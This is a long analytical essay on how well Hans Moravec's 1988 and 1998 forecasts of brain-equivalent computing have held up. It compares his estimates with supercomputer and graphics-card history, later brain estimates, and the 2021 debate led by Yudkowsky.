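# How Well Moravec's Hardware-Based AI Forecast Has Held Up

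## What Moravec predicted, and for which year

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 for work on a camera-guided robot that crossed cluttered obstacle courses. He then directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), and again ten years later in *Robot*, he estimated how fast a computer would have to run to do the work of a human brain, then used the falling price of computing to predict the year in which that speed would become affordable.

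Moravec gave speeds in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The 100 million MIPS he settled on in 1998 is 10^14 instructions per second. Engineers now rate supercomputers and AI chips in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, explains these operations as additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. The two units are close but not identical, since an instruction may move data or test a condition without doing arithmetic.

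Moravec estimated a computing speed that would be enough to do the brain's work, called here his brain estimate. The supercomputer date is the year in which a machine costing about $10 million reaches that speed, and the cheap-machine date is the year in which a machine costing about $1,000 does. Neither is a date for human-level AI, which here means a machine that can do the full range of what people do.

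### More power or more theory

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford, writing programs that judged distance from camera images. The laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe ran at about 1 MIPS, and one simple filtering operation over a million-pixel picture took at least 160 seconds. Moravec (1976) described in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* how this slowed research. His program for steering a vehicle past obstacles needed several minutes per frame, and he often had to process tens of frames before he could tell whether a change had helped. A trial therefore took hours, and testing an idea that needed ten or a hundred times more computing took days or weeks.

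Moravec concluded that computing power was the main limit on AI. His adviser John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed. In his 2004 note *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled McCarthy arguing that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec argued that faster machines would let researchers run crude methods, compare them by experiment and improve the ones that worked. He compared this to aviation, writing that flight is heartbreakingly difficult with a weak engine, that a shingle will fly with enough power, and that designers learn aerodynamics fastest once they have some bad aeroplanes to study.

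McCarthy replied within the month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. But he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase, so the two men disagreed less than the joke about Newtons suggests. McCarthy maintained the rest of his position in *What is artificial intelligence?*, a later set of questions and answers, where he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them."

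Moravec's view implied that AI should advance as computers got cheaper, but its progress had been disappointing for decades. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) blamed shrinking budgets. Researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. The computing speed a dollar bought rose about as fast as budgets shrank, so the typical AI program stayed at 1 MIPS for thirty years. After 1990, the speed available to each program began to climb, and machines started to read text, recognize speech and drive cross-country.

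The economist Robin Hanson questioned this evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), pointing out that many AI researchers had avoided vision and speech because they thought speed limited those fields. They had worked instead on problems limited by how much a program knows, and there was no particular reason to expect faster hardware to help with those. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, when most human intuition is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and vast knowledge. Hanson noticed that this left open where the knowledge comes from. Pressed again, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given 100 trillion operations per second overnight, but he maintained that computer power set the pace of AI under the circumstances of the time.

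### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) chose the retina as his sample of nervous tissue because engineers had already programmed computers to do its job. By his account, the optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals whether light is changing, over space or over time, in one small patch of the image. The retina therefore delivers about a million edge and motion detections per image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs use about 100 instructions for each detection.

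- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- Brain: 100,000 times the retina's volume × 1,000 MIPS = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The factor of 100,000 is a round number. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most a twentieth of a cubic centimetre. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres has at least 30,000 times that volume.

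The estimate applies to efficient programs that reproduce what brain tissue accomplishes. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind programs that imitate the combined output of groups of about a thousand neurons. The estimate also covers only running compute, the speed a finished system needs to operate. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robot software on much larger machines, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own computer, and then copy the result into each robot.

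He offered two cross-checks. The first used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses holds about a byte, the brain stores 100 million megabytes. Computers had kept a ratio of one megabyte per MIPS throughout their history, so that much memory corresponds to 100 million MIPS. The second used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the comparison is weak support for the estimate.

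In 1988 he had started from the same billion operations per second for the retina but arrived at 10^13 for the brain, a tenth of his later estimate. In a 2004 note, he explained that he had scaled up by number of neurons in the first book and by volume in the second, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts he printed in 1998, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, don't quite fit this explanation. They give a ratio of only 1,000, while the 1988 estimate implies 10,000.

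Anders Sandberg, another reviewer of the 1998 paper, thought neurons were the right basis for comparison. Moravec answered that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, from the same material and energy, so natural selection should maximize computation per unit of volume. He admitted that the retina is atypical. It has to be thin and transparent, so it may have evolved to be unusually dense, which would make his figure for the brain too high. The same constraint may instead have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use, which would make his figure too low.

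### From an Apollo project to a home computer

Both of those figures revised an earlier estimate. In the 1970s, Moravec had compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits. He counted 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and calculated that the brain had roughly a million times the power of a PDP-10. At 1 MIPS per PDP-10, that is 10^12 operations per second. He recalled in 2004 that colleagues thought this "horribly pessimistic" because it meant that their computers were a million times too slow.

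He nevertheless thought the gap could close quickly. The price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade, and Intel had begun to put a whole computer on a chip. According to the 2004 note, he believed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million such chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he could see that no such programme was coming. He then thought a supercomputer of the required power could exist in about 20 years if people put in as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories did.

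Those two forecasts depended on funding that never came. David Villa, another of the 1998 commentators, asked why nobody simply paid for a human-level machine. Moravec answered that it would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that only a small circle expected AI to produce anything comparable to the atomic bomb, which had led governments to fund physics.

His texts from the time do not match the recollection exactly. In the 1976 essay he predicted that human equivalence would cost a million dollars in ten years. A small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 then cost about $1,000, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars, and he expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within the decade. The billions he remembered in 2004 are closer to the cost at 1976 prices. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) forecast that a sufficiently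 powerful computer would cost $10 million by the 21st century. He reasoned that the job would then take $100 billion worth of supercomputers at current prices, and that costs would fall 10,000-fold in 20 years. In that passage he relied only on falling prices and did not mention a weapons-laboratory effort.

By the mid-1980s Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would provide even a supercomputer for AI, and in *Mind Children* he based his forecast on the falling price of computing. He took the same approach in 1998, arguing that nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to producing one artificial person when millions of real people were available. Humanlike machines would therefore make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. This version of the forecast didn't depend on a funder, but it did require the price of computing to keep falling for three more decades. Moravec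 answered engineers who doubted this by recalling that others had predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s, after which it sped up.

### The dated claims

| Year of statement | Machine and price | Speed | Expected date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Supercomputer, $10 million | 10^13 operations per second | Before 2010 | Hardware |
| 1988 | Personal computer, $1,000 | 10^13 operations per second | By 2030 | Hardware |
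| 1988 | None given | None given | Within fifty years, about 2038 | Robots with human intelligence |
| 1998 | Supercomputer, tens of millions of dollars | 10^14 instructions per second | Within a decade, about 2008 | Hardware |
| 1998 | Cheap or home computer, about $1,000 | 10^14 instructions per second | "In the 2020s"; "before 2030" | Hardware |
| 1998 | None given | None given | Within half a century, about 2048 | Machines matching people in every skill |

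Moravec made his 1988 hardware dates conditional on the then-current rate of improvement continuing into the 21st century. Later readers have disagreed about whether he also expected human-level AI by 2010.

Moravec expected human-level robots to arrive after the cheap hardware, by about eight years in his 1988 book and roughly twenty in his 1998 one. Kirkus Reviews opened its review of the first, *Mind Children*, with his statement that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. Later in the book, he wrote that the robots working beside people in half a century would reason astonishingly better than humans, but would probably perceive and move only about as well. In 1998 he pictured human skills as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared advancing computers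 to a flood that would cover those peaks within another half century. In *Rise of the Robots*, a popular article from 1999, he similarly predicted that robot brains running 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, and he paired such dates with a timetable of robot generations.

### Where his statements disagree

The 1988 book predicted that a $1,000 machine would match the brain's estimated computing power by 2030. In 2004 Moravec remembered having predicted this for a $10,000 machine "by about 2020 or 2030". He misremembered the price, but this changes the date only modestly. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) put the historical improvement at a thousandfold every twenty years, or tenfold in a little under seven. At that rate, a $1,000 machine in 2030 implies a $10,000 machine in about 2023, which is within the range he remembered, and a $10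 million machine in about 2003, which is consistent with "before 2010".

Moravec's statements of the 1998 forecast give the same price but different years. He wrote "in the 2020s" in the paper's abstract and "before 2030" in its body, and by 2004 he recalled the prediction as "about 2030". All three dates are later than the growth rate he was reporting would suggest. By his account, computer power doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so personal computers had to become about a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. That would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, or until 2027 at one every 18 months, so a date in the later 2020s leaves room for a slowdown.

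Moravec's dates vary most for machine ability. In the 1978 essay he compared technology with evolution, found that it had taken thirty years to go from electronic switching to computers and thirty more to reach semi-intelligent programs, and inferred "truly smart machines by 2010." *Mind Children* puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028, which some readers take to mean intelligent machines and others the hardware alone. The book's passages on robots are set ten years later. In the 1998 exchange with his reviewers, Moravec wrote that he was happy to work patiently towards "AI around 2020", nearly three decades before the flood of computer performance described in his paper would cover the last peaks of human ability. A toy model he had sent Hanson three weeks earlier shows how he could get such an early date. It starts with researchers using 100-MIPS machines, halves the cost of computing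 every year, and has full human performance arrive in year 20, as soon as the machines reach 100 million MIPS, with no extra time for the software.

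## Whether the hardware arrived on schedule

Moravec attached a speed, a price and a year to each of his hardware forecasts, so readers can check them separately from his expectations for software. Supercomputers reached both of his brain estimates ahead of time. Consumer graphics cards reached the 1988 estimate about fifteen years early and the 1998 one within the decade he named, at least by their rated speed. However, their memory has fallen far behind, and later estimates of the brain's requirement have tended to be higher than his.

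### The supercomputer date

TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. The first machine past 10^13 FLOP/s was Japan's Earth Simulator. *TOP500 Supercomputers for June 2002* (2002) lists it at 35.86 trillion operations per second and the next fastest machine at 7.2 trillion. It cost $400 million, according to *Success Of Japan's Earth Simulator To Spur Big Changes* (Nance, 2002). It reached the speed Moravec forecast well before his 2010 deadline, but at forty times his price.

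A far cheaper machine passed the mark the following year. Virginia Tech wanted a supercomputer for about $5 million, but every vendor's proposal was too expensive or too slow. After Apple announced its G5 desktop computer in June 2003, the university ordered 1,100 of them and connected them into a cluster called System X. GCN (2004), a trade publication, put the final cost at $5.2 million, when machines near the top of the ranking typically cost $25 million to $200 million. System X ran at 10.28 trillion FLOP/s and took third place.

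Moravec's 2004 note cited this machine, dating it to 2004 and pricing it at about $6 million, but it appears on the November 2003 TOP500 list. More than 150 volunteers helped assemble it for pizza and T-shirts, so a commercial buyer would have paid more than $5.2 million. Even at nearly twice the price, the machine would have met the 1988 forecast six years early.

Moravec's 1998 brain estimate was ten times higher, at about 10^14 operations per second, and the first machine to reach it was IBM's BlueGene/L at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A quarter of the planned system ran at 70.72 trillion FLOP/s in TOP500's *November 2004* list. The laboratory announced that the machine had passed 100 trillion when it was half installed, and TOP500's *June 2005* list had it at 136.8 trillion, with the runner-up at 91.29 trillion. The system doubled in size again that autumn and reached 280.6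 trillion. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described this as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which implies a brain estimate about the same as Moravec's.

Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers of a decade later would be "more than powerful enough". In June 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ran at 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times his estimate. *TOP500—Department of Energy's 'Roadrunner' breaks petaflop* (Oil IT Journal, 2008) gave its cost as $100 million, and *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (Jackson and Jackson, 2008) gave about $130 million. At the same price per FLOP/s, a machine a tenth as fast would have cost $10 million to $13 million, which fits the "tens of millions of dollars" he had in mind.

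The first machine to reach Moravec's 1988 target of 10^13 FLOP/s dates from 2002, and System X met his price in 2003. Some later accounts say the forecast came true in 2008, several years too late. Two figures from that June's TOP500 list may explain the mistake. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) announced that Roadrunner was the first machine past 10^15 FLOP/s, which is a hundred times the 1988 target. TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) reports that even the slowest of the 500 machines ran at 9.0 trillion FLOP/s, so by then 10^13 was close to the minimum for getting onto the list.

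### The cheap-machine date

The cheap hardware came from video games. A graphics card carries a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, originally to draw images and now also to run AI models. Manufacturers rate a card by its peak speed, the number of operations it would do if every unit were always busy. For Nvidia's RTX 5090, each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick:

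- 21,760 units × 2 operations × 2.407 billion ticks per second = 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

That rating is for single precision, which uses 32 bits per number. The table lists the first consumer cards past 10^13 and the top Nvidia cards that followed. The 1998 prices are adjusted with the US consumer price index.

| Card | Launch | Launch price | In 1998 dollars | Peak speed, 32-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Memory |
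|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon R9 295X2 | April 2014 | $1,499 | $1,030 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 8 GB |
| Titan X | August 2016 | $1,200 | $810 | 11 | 9.2 | 12 GB |
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $1,199 | $770 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 11 GB |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | $1,499 | $940 | 35.6 | 23.7 | 24 GB |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,599 | $870 | 82.6 | 51.7 | 24 GB |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | $1,030 | 104.8 | 52.4 | 32 GB |

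In 1988, Moravec forecast that a $1,000 machine would perform 10^13 operations per second by 2030. AMD's Radeon R9 295X2 passed that speed in 2014 with two chips on one card (TechSpot, *AMD Radeon R9 295X2*), and retailers later sold it for as little as $999, according to TechPowerUp. Nvidia's Pascal Titan X passed it with a single chip in 2016 (bit-tech, *Nvidia outs new Pascal Titan X*). Both cards cost less than Moravec had allowed, since $1,000 in 1988 was worth about $2,000 by then.

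The date when graphics cards reached 10^14 FLOP/s depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition review* compares Nvidia's top cards over four generations. The RTX 2080 Ti, from 2018, reached 108 trillion FLOP/s at half precision (16-bit), using separate units built for multiplying matrices. At single precision (32-bit), the RTX 5090 was the first of these cards to pass 100 trillion, in January 2025. Moravec allowed each synapse only one byte (8 bits) of stored state, so 16-bit arithmetic isn't obviously too coarse for the job he had in mind.

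A graphics card also needs a computer around it. In 2018, $1,000 of 1998 money was about $1,550, so an RTX 2080 Ti left about $350 for the rest of the machine. The RTX 5090 used up the whole budget, and list prices understate what people paid. Tom's Hardware noted that the RTX 4090 had often sold for over $2,000 and expected the RTX 5090 to be scarce as well. A complete machine with 10^14 FLOP/s at single precision therefore still cost more than Moravec's $1,000 in early 2025, though his forecast runs to the end of the decade.

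### Rated speed, useful speed and memory

A card rated at 10^14 FLOP/s is not a 100-million-MIPS computer in Moravec's sense, because his brain estimate was for a universal machine, one that can run any program at that speed. He distinguished such machines sharply from specialized hardware, rating Deep Blue's chess chips at 3 million MIPS for playing chess but the machine's general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS. He also thought a universal machine might need ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task.

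Graphics cards fall somewhere between those two cases. Their arithmetic units work in groups that carry out the same instruction at once, so a program that must treat each piece of data differently leaves many units idle. Supplying the units with data is also hard. The RTX 5090 can read 1,792 billion bytes per second from its memory, or 448 billion 32-bit numbers, so a program must perform about 234 operations on each number it fetches to keep all the units busy. The figure was 87 for the RTX 2080 Ti, so the problem has grown as the cards have become faster.

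If an ordinary program ran at a tenth of the rated speed, the RTX 5090 would meet the 1988 estimate but fall short of the 1998 one by a factor of ten. That discount is probably too large for AI, because neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which reuses each number many times. Moravec's own starting point, edge and motion detection across an image, also suits a chip that repeats one operation over many pixels. The supercomputer scores need less correction because they are measured speeds. System X, for example, achieved 58.4 percent of its theoretical peak on Linpack. But Linpack also tests matrix arithmetic, so the scores are a poor guide to the speed of programs that jump around in memory.

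Memory is a clearer failure. Moravec wanted 100 million megabytes, or 10^14 bytes, to match the brain's synapses. Supercomputers reached that roughly on time. The Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes (10^13 bytes), according to THOCP's *nec ess*, and Roadrunner had 98 terabytes in 2008, almost exactly his figure. But the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so holding 10^14 bytes would take 3,125 cards, with a combined list price of more than $6 million.

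Between the Titan X and the RTX 5090, speed per dollar rose nearly sixfold, while memory per dollar rose only 60 percent. Ordinary main memory and disks are much cheaper, but the graphics chip reads from them far more slowly. Moravec wrote that computers with little memory for their speed "seem fast, but unnecessarily limited to small programs," and he described video processors as having many MIPS per megabyte.

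This also weakens Moravec's memory-based check on his brain estimate, which relied on a constant ratio of one megabyte per MIPS. If one FLOP/s counts as one instruction per second, the RTX 5090 has about 0.0003 megabytes per MIPS. Moravec attributed the old ratio to customers deciding whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. Buyers of graphics cards have evidently favored speed, so the ratio reflects what people use computers for and offers little independent evidence about brains.

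### Why the curve flattened

In his 1998 paper, Moravec argued that smaller components "operate more quickly with less energy." Engineers call the underlying rule Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues at IBM in 1974. If a manufacturer halves every dimension of a transistor and its voltage, the transistor can switch twice as fast while using a quarter of the power. Four of these transistors fit in the space of one, so a chip of the same size can hold four times as many, running at twice the speed, without producing more heat.

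The rule stopped working in the mid-2000s. Very small transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leakage gets worse if the operating voltage keeps falling. Once voltage stopped shrinking in step with size, running chips faster made them hotter. The processors in System X ran at 2 GHz in 2003, and the RTX 5090 is rated at 2.4 GHz. Almost all the improvement since then has come from adding parallel units, and even this has taken more electricity. Nvidia's top card drew 260 watts in 2018 and 575 watts in 2025.

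Moravec had seen such warnings in 1996 articles about heat and about electrons tunnelling out of transistors that had become too small. He answered that laboratories already had new devices, in particular single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which work better as they get smaller. He expected them to start taking over within about a decade, after which "the pace of computer progress may steepen further." They didn't take over, and progress slowed. The engineers he disagreed with were right about the physical problem, although the industry reached his target without the new devices.

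The table of cards gives a rough measure of the slowdown. From the Titan X to the RTX 5090, speed per dollar rose by a factor of 5.7 in eight and a half years. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about eleven years, or a little under ten after adjusting for inflation. Nearly all of the gain came before 2023, as the RTX 5090 offers only about 1 percent more speed per dollar than the RTX 4090. Broader surveys also show a slowdown. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, estimated in 2017 that a tenfold fall in the price of computing was taking 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found in 2022 that speed per dollar across 470 graphics cards had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006, a rate of tenfold in about eight years.

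Moravec's two 1988 dates imply a much faster fall in price. A drop from $10 million in 2010 to $1,000 in 2030 is 10,000-fold in twenty years, or tenfold every five. The yearly doubling he reported in 1998 is faster still, at tenfold in a little over three years.

The hardware still met Moravec's 1988 target early, in large part because of the switch to graphics chips. Between System X in 2003 and the R9 295X2 in 2014, the price of a given rated speed fell about 3,900-fold, much faster than he had predicted. This comparison overstates the drop, since it uses a peak 32-bit rating for the R9 295X2 but a measured 64-bit speed for System X, and compares the price of a component with that of a complete system. But buyers whose programs could run on a graphics chip did get a huge one-off saving, which offset slower progress afterwards. His 1998 dates also allowed extra time, which made up for part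 of the slowdown.

### If the brain estimate is wrong

All these dates assume that 10^13 or 10^14 is the right target. Carlsmith's 2020 report, the most thorough later treatment, compared several ways of estimating how much computing speed would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. His estimates mostly fell between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both of Moravec's figures fall at the low end of the main range. This support is only partly independent, because one of Carlsmith's methods uses the same comparison with the retina.

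In 2015, AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. TEPS depends more on communication inside the machine than on arithmetic. The group counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed link, multiplied the number of synapses by the average firing rate, and got between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Supercomputers of the time could do far more arithmetic operations than link traversals per second, so one with the brain's TEPS would have had roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at least a hundred times Moravec's 1998 estimate. On this view, the brain's advantage is in moving information around, which is also where graphics cards are weakest.

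An error in the brain estimate matters more when prices fall slowly. At the rate implied by the 1988 dates, a target ten times too low delays the hardware by five years, and one a hundred times too low delays it by ten. Moravec could reasonably treat such errors as minor. At the measured rates they are much more serious:

| Time for a tenfold price fall | Delay if the brain needs 10 times more | Delay if it needs 100 times more |
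|---|---|---|
| 5 years (1988 forecast) | 5 years | 10 years |
| About 8 years (Epoch AI) | 8 years | 16 years |
| About 11 years (Titan X to RTX 5090) | 11 years | 22 years |
| 10 to 16 years (AI Impacts) | 10 to 16 years | 20 to 32 years |

If performance grows at the eleven-year rate from the RTX 5090's release in January 2025, a card at the same price would reach Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s in about 2036 and 10^17 in the late 2050s. Those dates are for 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia also rates the RTX 5090 at 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, which some AI models can use. By that measure, the card already exceeded Carlsmith's central figure when it went on sale.

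## Whether human-level ability followed the hardware

The first machine to reach Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power started work in 2002, and nothing like human-level AI appeared in the following decade. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this as its first example of a forecast that turns a number from biology into a date for AI. Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts never work, though several commenters on the essay thought he had misread Moravec.

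### The case for failure

Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue, and he invented Moravec's lines. The fictional Moravec predicts "strong AI" for about 2010, the year by which a $10 million supercomputer should match the brain. Yudkowsky credited the real Moravec's hardware forecast, although he dated the hardware's arrival to 2008, later than it came. He objected to the inference from hardware to AI.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph for the first but nothing for the other two. As knowledge improves, less computing power is needed, and AI becomes possible once the available power meets that requirement. Moravec instead drew the requirement as a fixed line at the level of the brain.

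Yudkowsky also gave reasons to doubt that the brain's level of computing power is a special threshold for AI. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred consecutive steps in a quick act of perception and has to do a great deal in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in a row, which allows methods that need much less computation for some tasks. He therefore expected that a designer who understood intelligence could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain, while one who didn't might need far more. He compared Moravec's reasoning to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Chips and brains clearly use energy too differently for that prediction to work, and he thought they use computation just as differently.

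The invented Moravec replies that his estimate is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of a thousand, which is only ten years of progress, so the forecast becomes 2000 to 2020. This reply is weaker now than in 1988, because at the rate Epoch AI measured for graphics cards, a thousandfold error would shift the forecast by about 24 years. The invented Moravec also suggests that evolution works without foresight, so engineers with the same computing power should do at least as well. Yudkowsky answers that, if so, supercomputers should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

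### Which machine Moravec was waiting for

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, pointed out in the comments that Moravec's 1998 paper predicted affordable hardware in the 2020s but didn't say how long it would take to turn into capable systems. Gwern took cheap hardware to be the point at which the research can properly begin. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec's 1988 and 1998 predictions shouldn't be treated as coming from the same forecaster. The later one may have been an update, made ten years on, when the earlier prediction looked less likely.

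Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this answer "uncharitable" and thought it probably came from a misreading. As far as he could tell, Yudkowsky had taken the 2010 prediction from one conditional sentence in *Mind Children* that gives hardware dates for a supercomputer and a personal computer. Christiano read the surrounding text as placing AI's transformative effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins.

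One commenter cited a heading in Moravec's 1988 book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", as a prediction of intelligent machines by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, skimmed the book and concluded that the forty years referred to the computing power of a personal computer. He found no earlier or more exact date for AI than a suggestion that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

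Yudkowsky answered that the Moravec of 1988 and of 1998 should be treated as different forecasters. The 1998 forecast may have been an update, made after the earlier prediction had come to look less likely.

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the largest supercomputers were nearly powerful enough to match a brain but were unlikely to be used for that, because they were needed more for scientific simulations. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable," he wrote. His 1998 date for AI therefore can't be the date when supercomputers became powerful enough to match a brain.

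Yudkowsky's suspicion about a revision is partly right. Between the two books, published ten years apart, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, and his date for full human ability moved from about 2038 to about 2048. But the revision started from about 2038, not 2010. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, reported Moravec's date for human-level robots as 2040, which is between the two books' dates. Moravec did predict "truly smart machines by 2010" in his 1978 essay, so Yudkowsky's criticism of the date fits that essay much better than the book he named.

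Getting the date right doesn't answer the rest of Yudkowsky's objection. In the toy model he sent to Robin Hanson in 1998, Moravec had moved the expected arrival of human-level AI from when supercomputers would be powerful enough to when cheap machines would be, but he still assumed that the intelligence would arrive with the hardware.

### Running a mind and training one

Moravec's dates all concern the compute needed to run a system, and language models need surprisingly little of it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. It performs about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 in total, to produce one word fragment. A machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second could in principle produce nearly 300 fragments a second, far faster than anyone talks. The main obstacle is again memory, since the parameters take up about 350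 gigabytes at 16 bits each and would need eleven RTX 5090 cards to hold them.

Training costs vastly more, because the computer has to process an enormous amount of text and adjust the parameters as it goes. One way to relate this to the brain is to count the operations a brain performs while it grows up and learns. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds:

- 10^14 operations per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds = 9.5 × 10^22, or roughly 10^23 operations.

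OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about three such lifetimes. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The table shows how many thirty-year lifetimes each training run represents under different estimates of the brain's computing power.

| Brain estimate | Operations in 30 years | GPT-3 (2020) | Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
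| 10^13 (Moravec, 1988) | 9.5 × 10^21 | 33 lifetimes | 53,000 lifetimes |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 9.5 × 10^22 | 3.3 lifetimes | 5,300 lifetimes |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 9.5 × 10^23 | a third of a lifetime | 530 lifetimes |

GPT-3 wrote fluent prose but was far less capable than a thirty-year-old, so the computing in a human lifetime was not enough with the methods of 2020. OpenAI also trained it on about 300 billion word fragments, while someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in only about 330 million words in thirty years. This comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. Moravec noted that the human genome has only a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so most of the detail has to come from development and experience. But a very good learning method might fit easily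 into a few billion bits, and nobody knows how much computing it would save.

Moravec expected manufacturers to do the training on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, cited this kind of expectation in Moravec's defence in his comment on the essay. A factory machine of that size would run at 10^17 operations per second. It could train GPT-3 in 36 days, but would need almost 160 years to train Grok 4. So Moravec accounted for training separately from running, but greatly underestimated the computing power needed to train the systems that now come closest to human ability.

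Training also undermines his argument that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer for one artificial person. By his own account, manufacturers could copy a trained program into any number of machines. A company can therefore spread the cost of training over all its users, which is why AI companies have been willing to spend far more than $20 million on a single model. Researchers moved to supercomputers built for AI before cheap machines could match the brain.

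The date when a brain-equivalent machine becomes cheap may still have been a reasonable guide, because the price of computing also affects training. When $1,000 buys 10^14 operations per second, $100 million buys 10^19, which is enough to perform 10^26 operations in about four months. At Moravec's 1998 estimate, that equals a thousand lifetimes of computation by a human brain. The calculation uses rated speeds and ignores buildings, networking and electricity, so a real project would cost several times more. But it suggests that cheap brain-equivalent machines and very large training runs should become affordable at around the same time, if somebody is willing to spend the money.

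### How much of the progress came from hardware

Shulman gave the most favourable general assessment of Moravec in the 2021 discussion, saying the forecasting methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". He said AI was "definitely years behind" the forecast and the slowdown in price-performance had surprised Moravec, but a boom that depended heavily on computing power was happening at roughly the scale Moravec had indicated. He argued mainly that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour devoted to AI by only a few, so anyone forecasting AI from its inputs should pay most attention to computing power.

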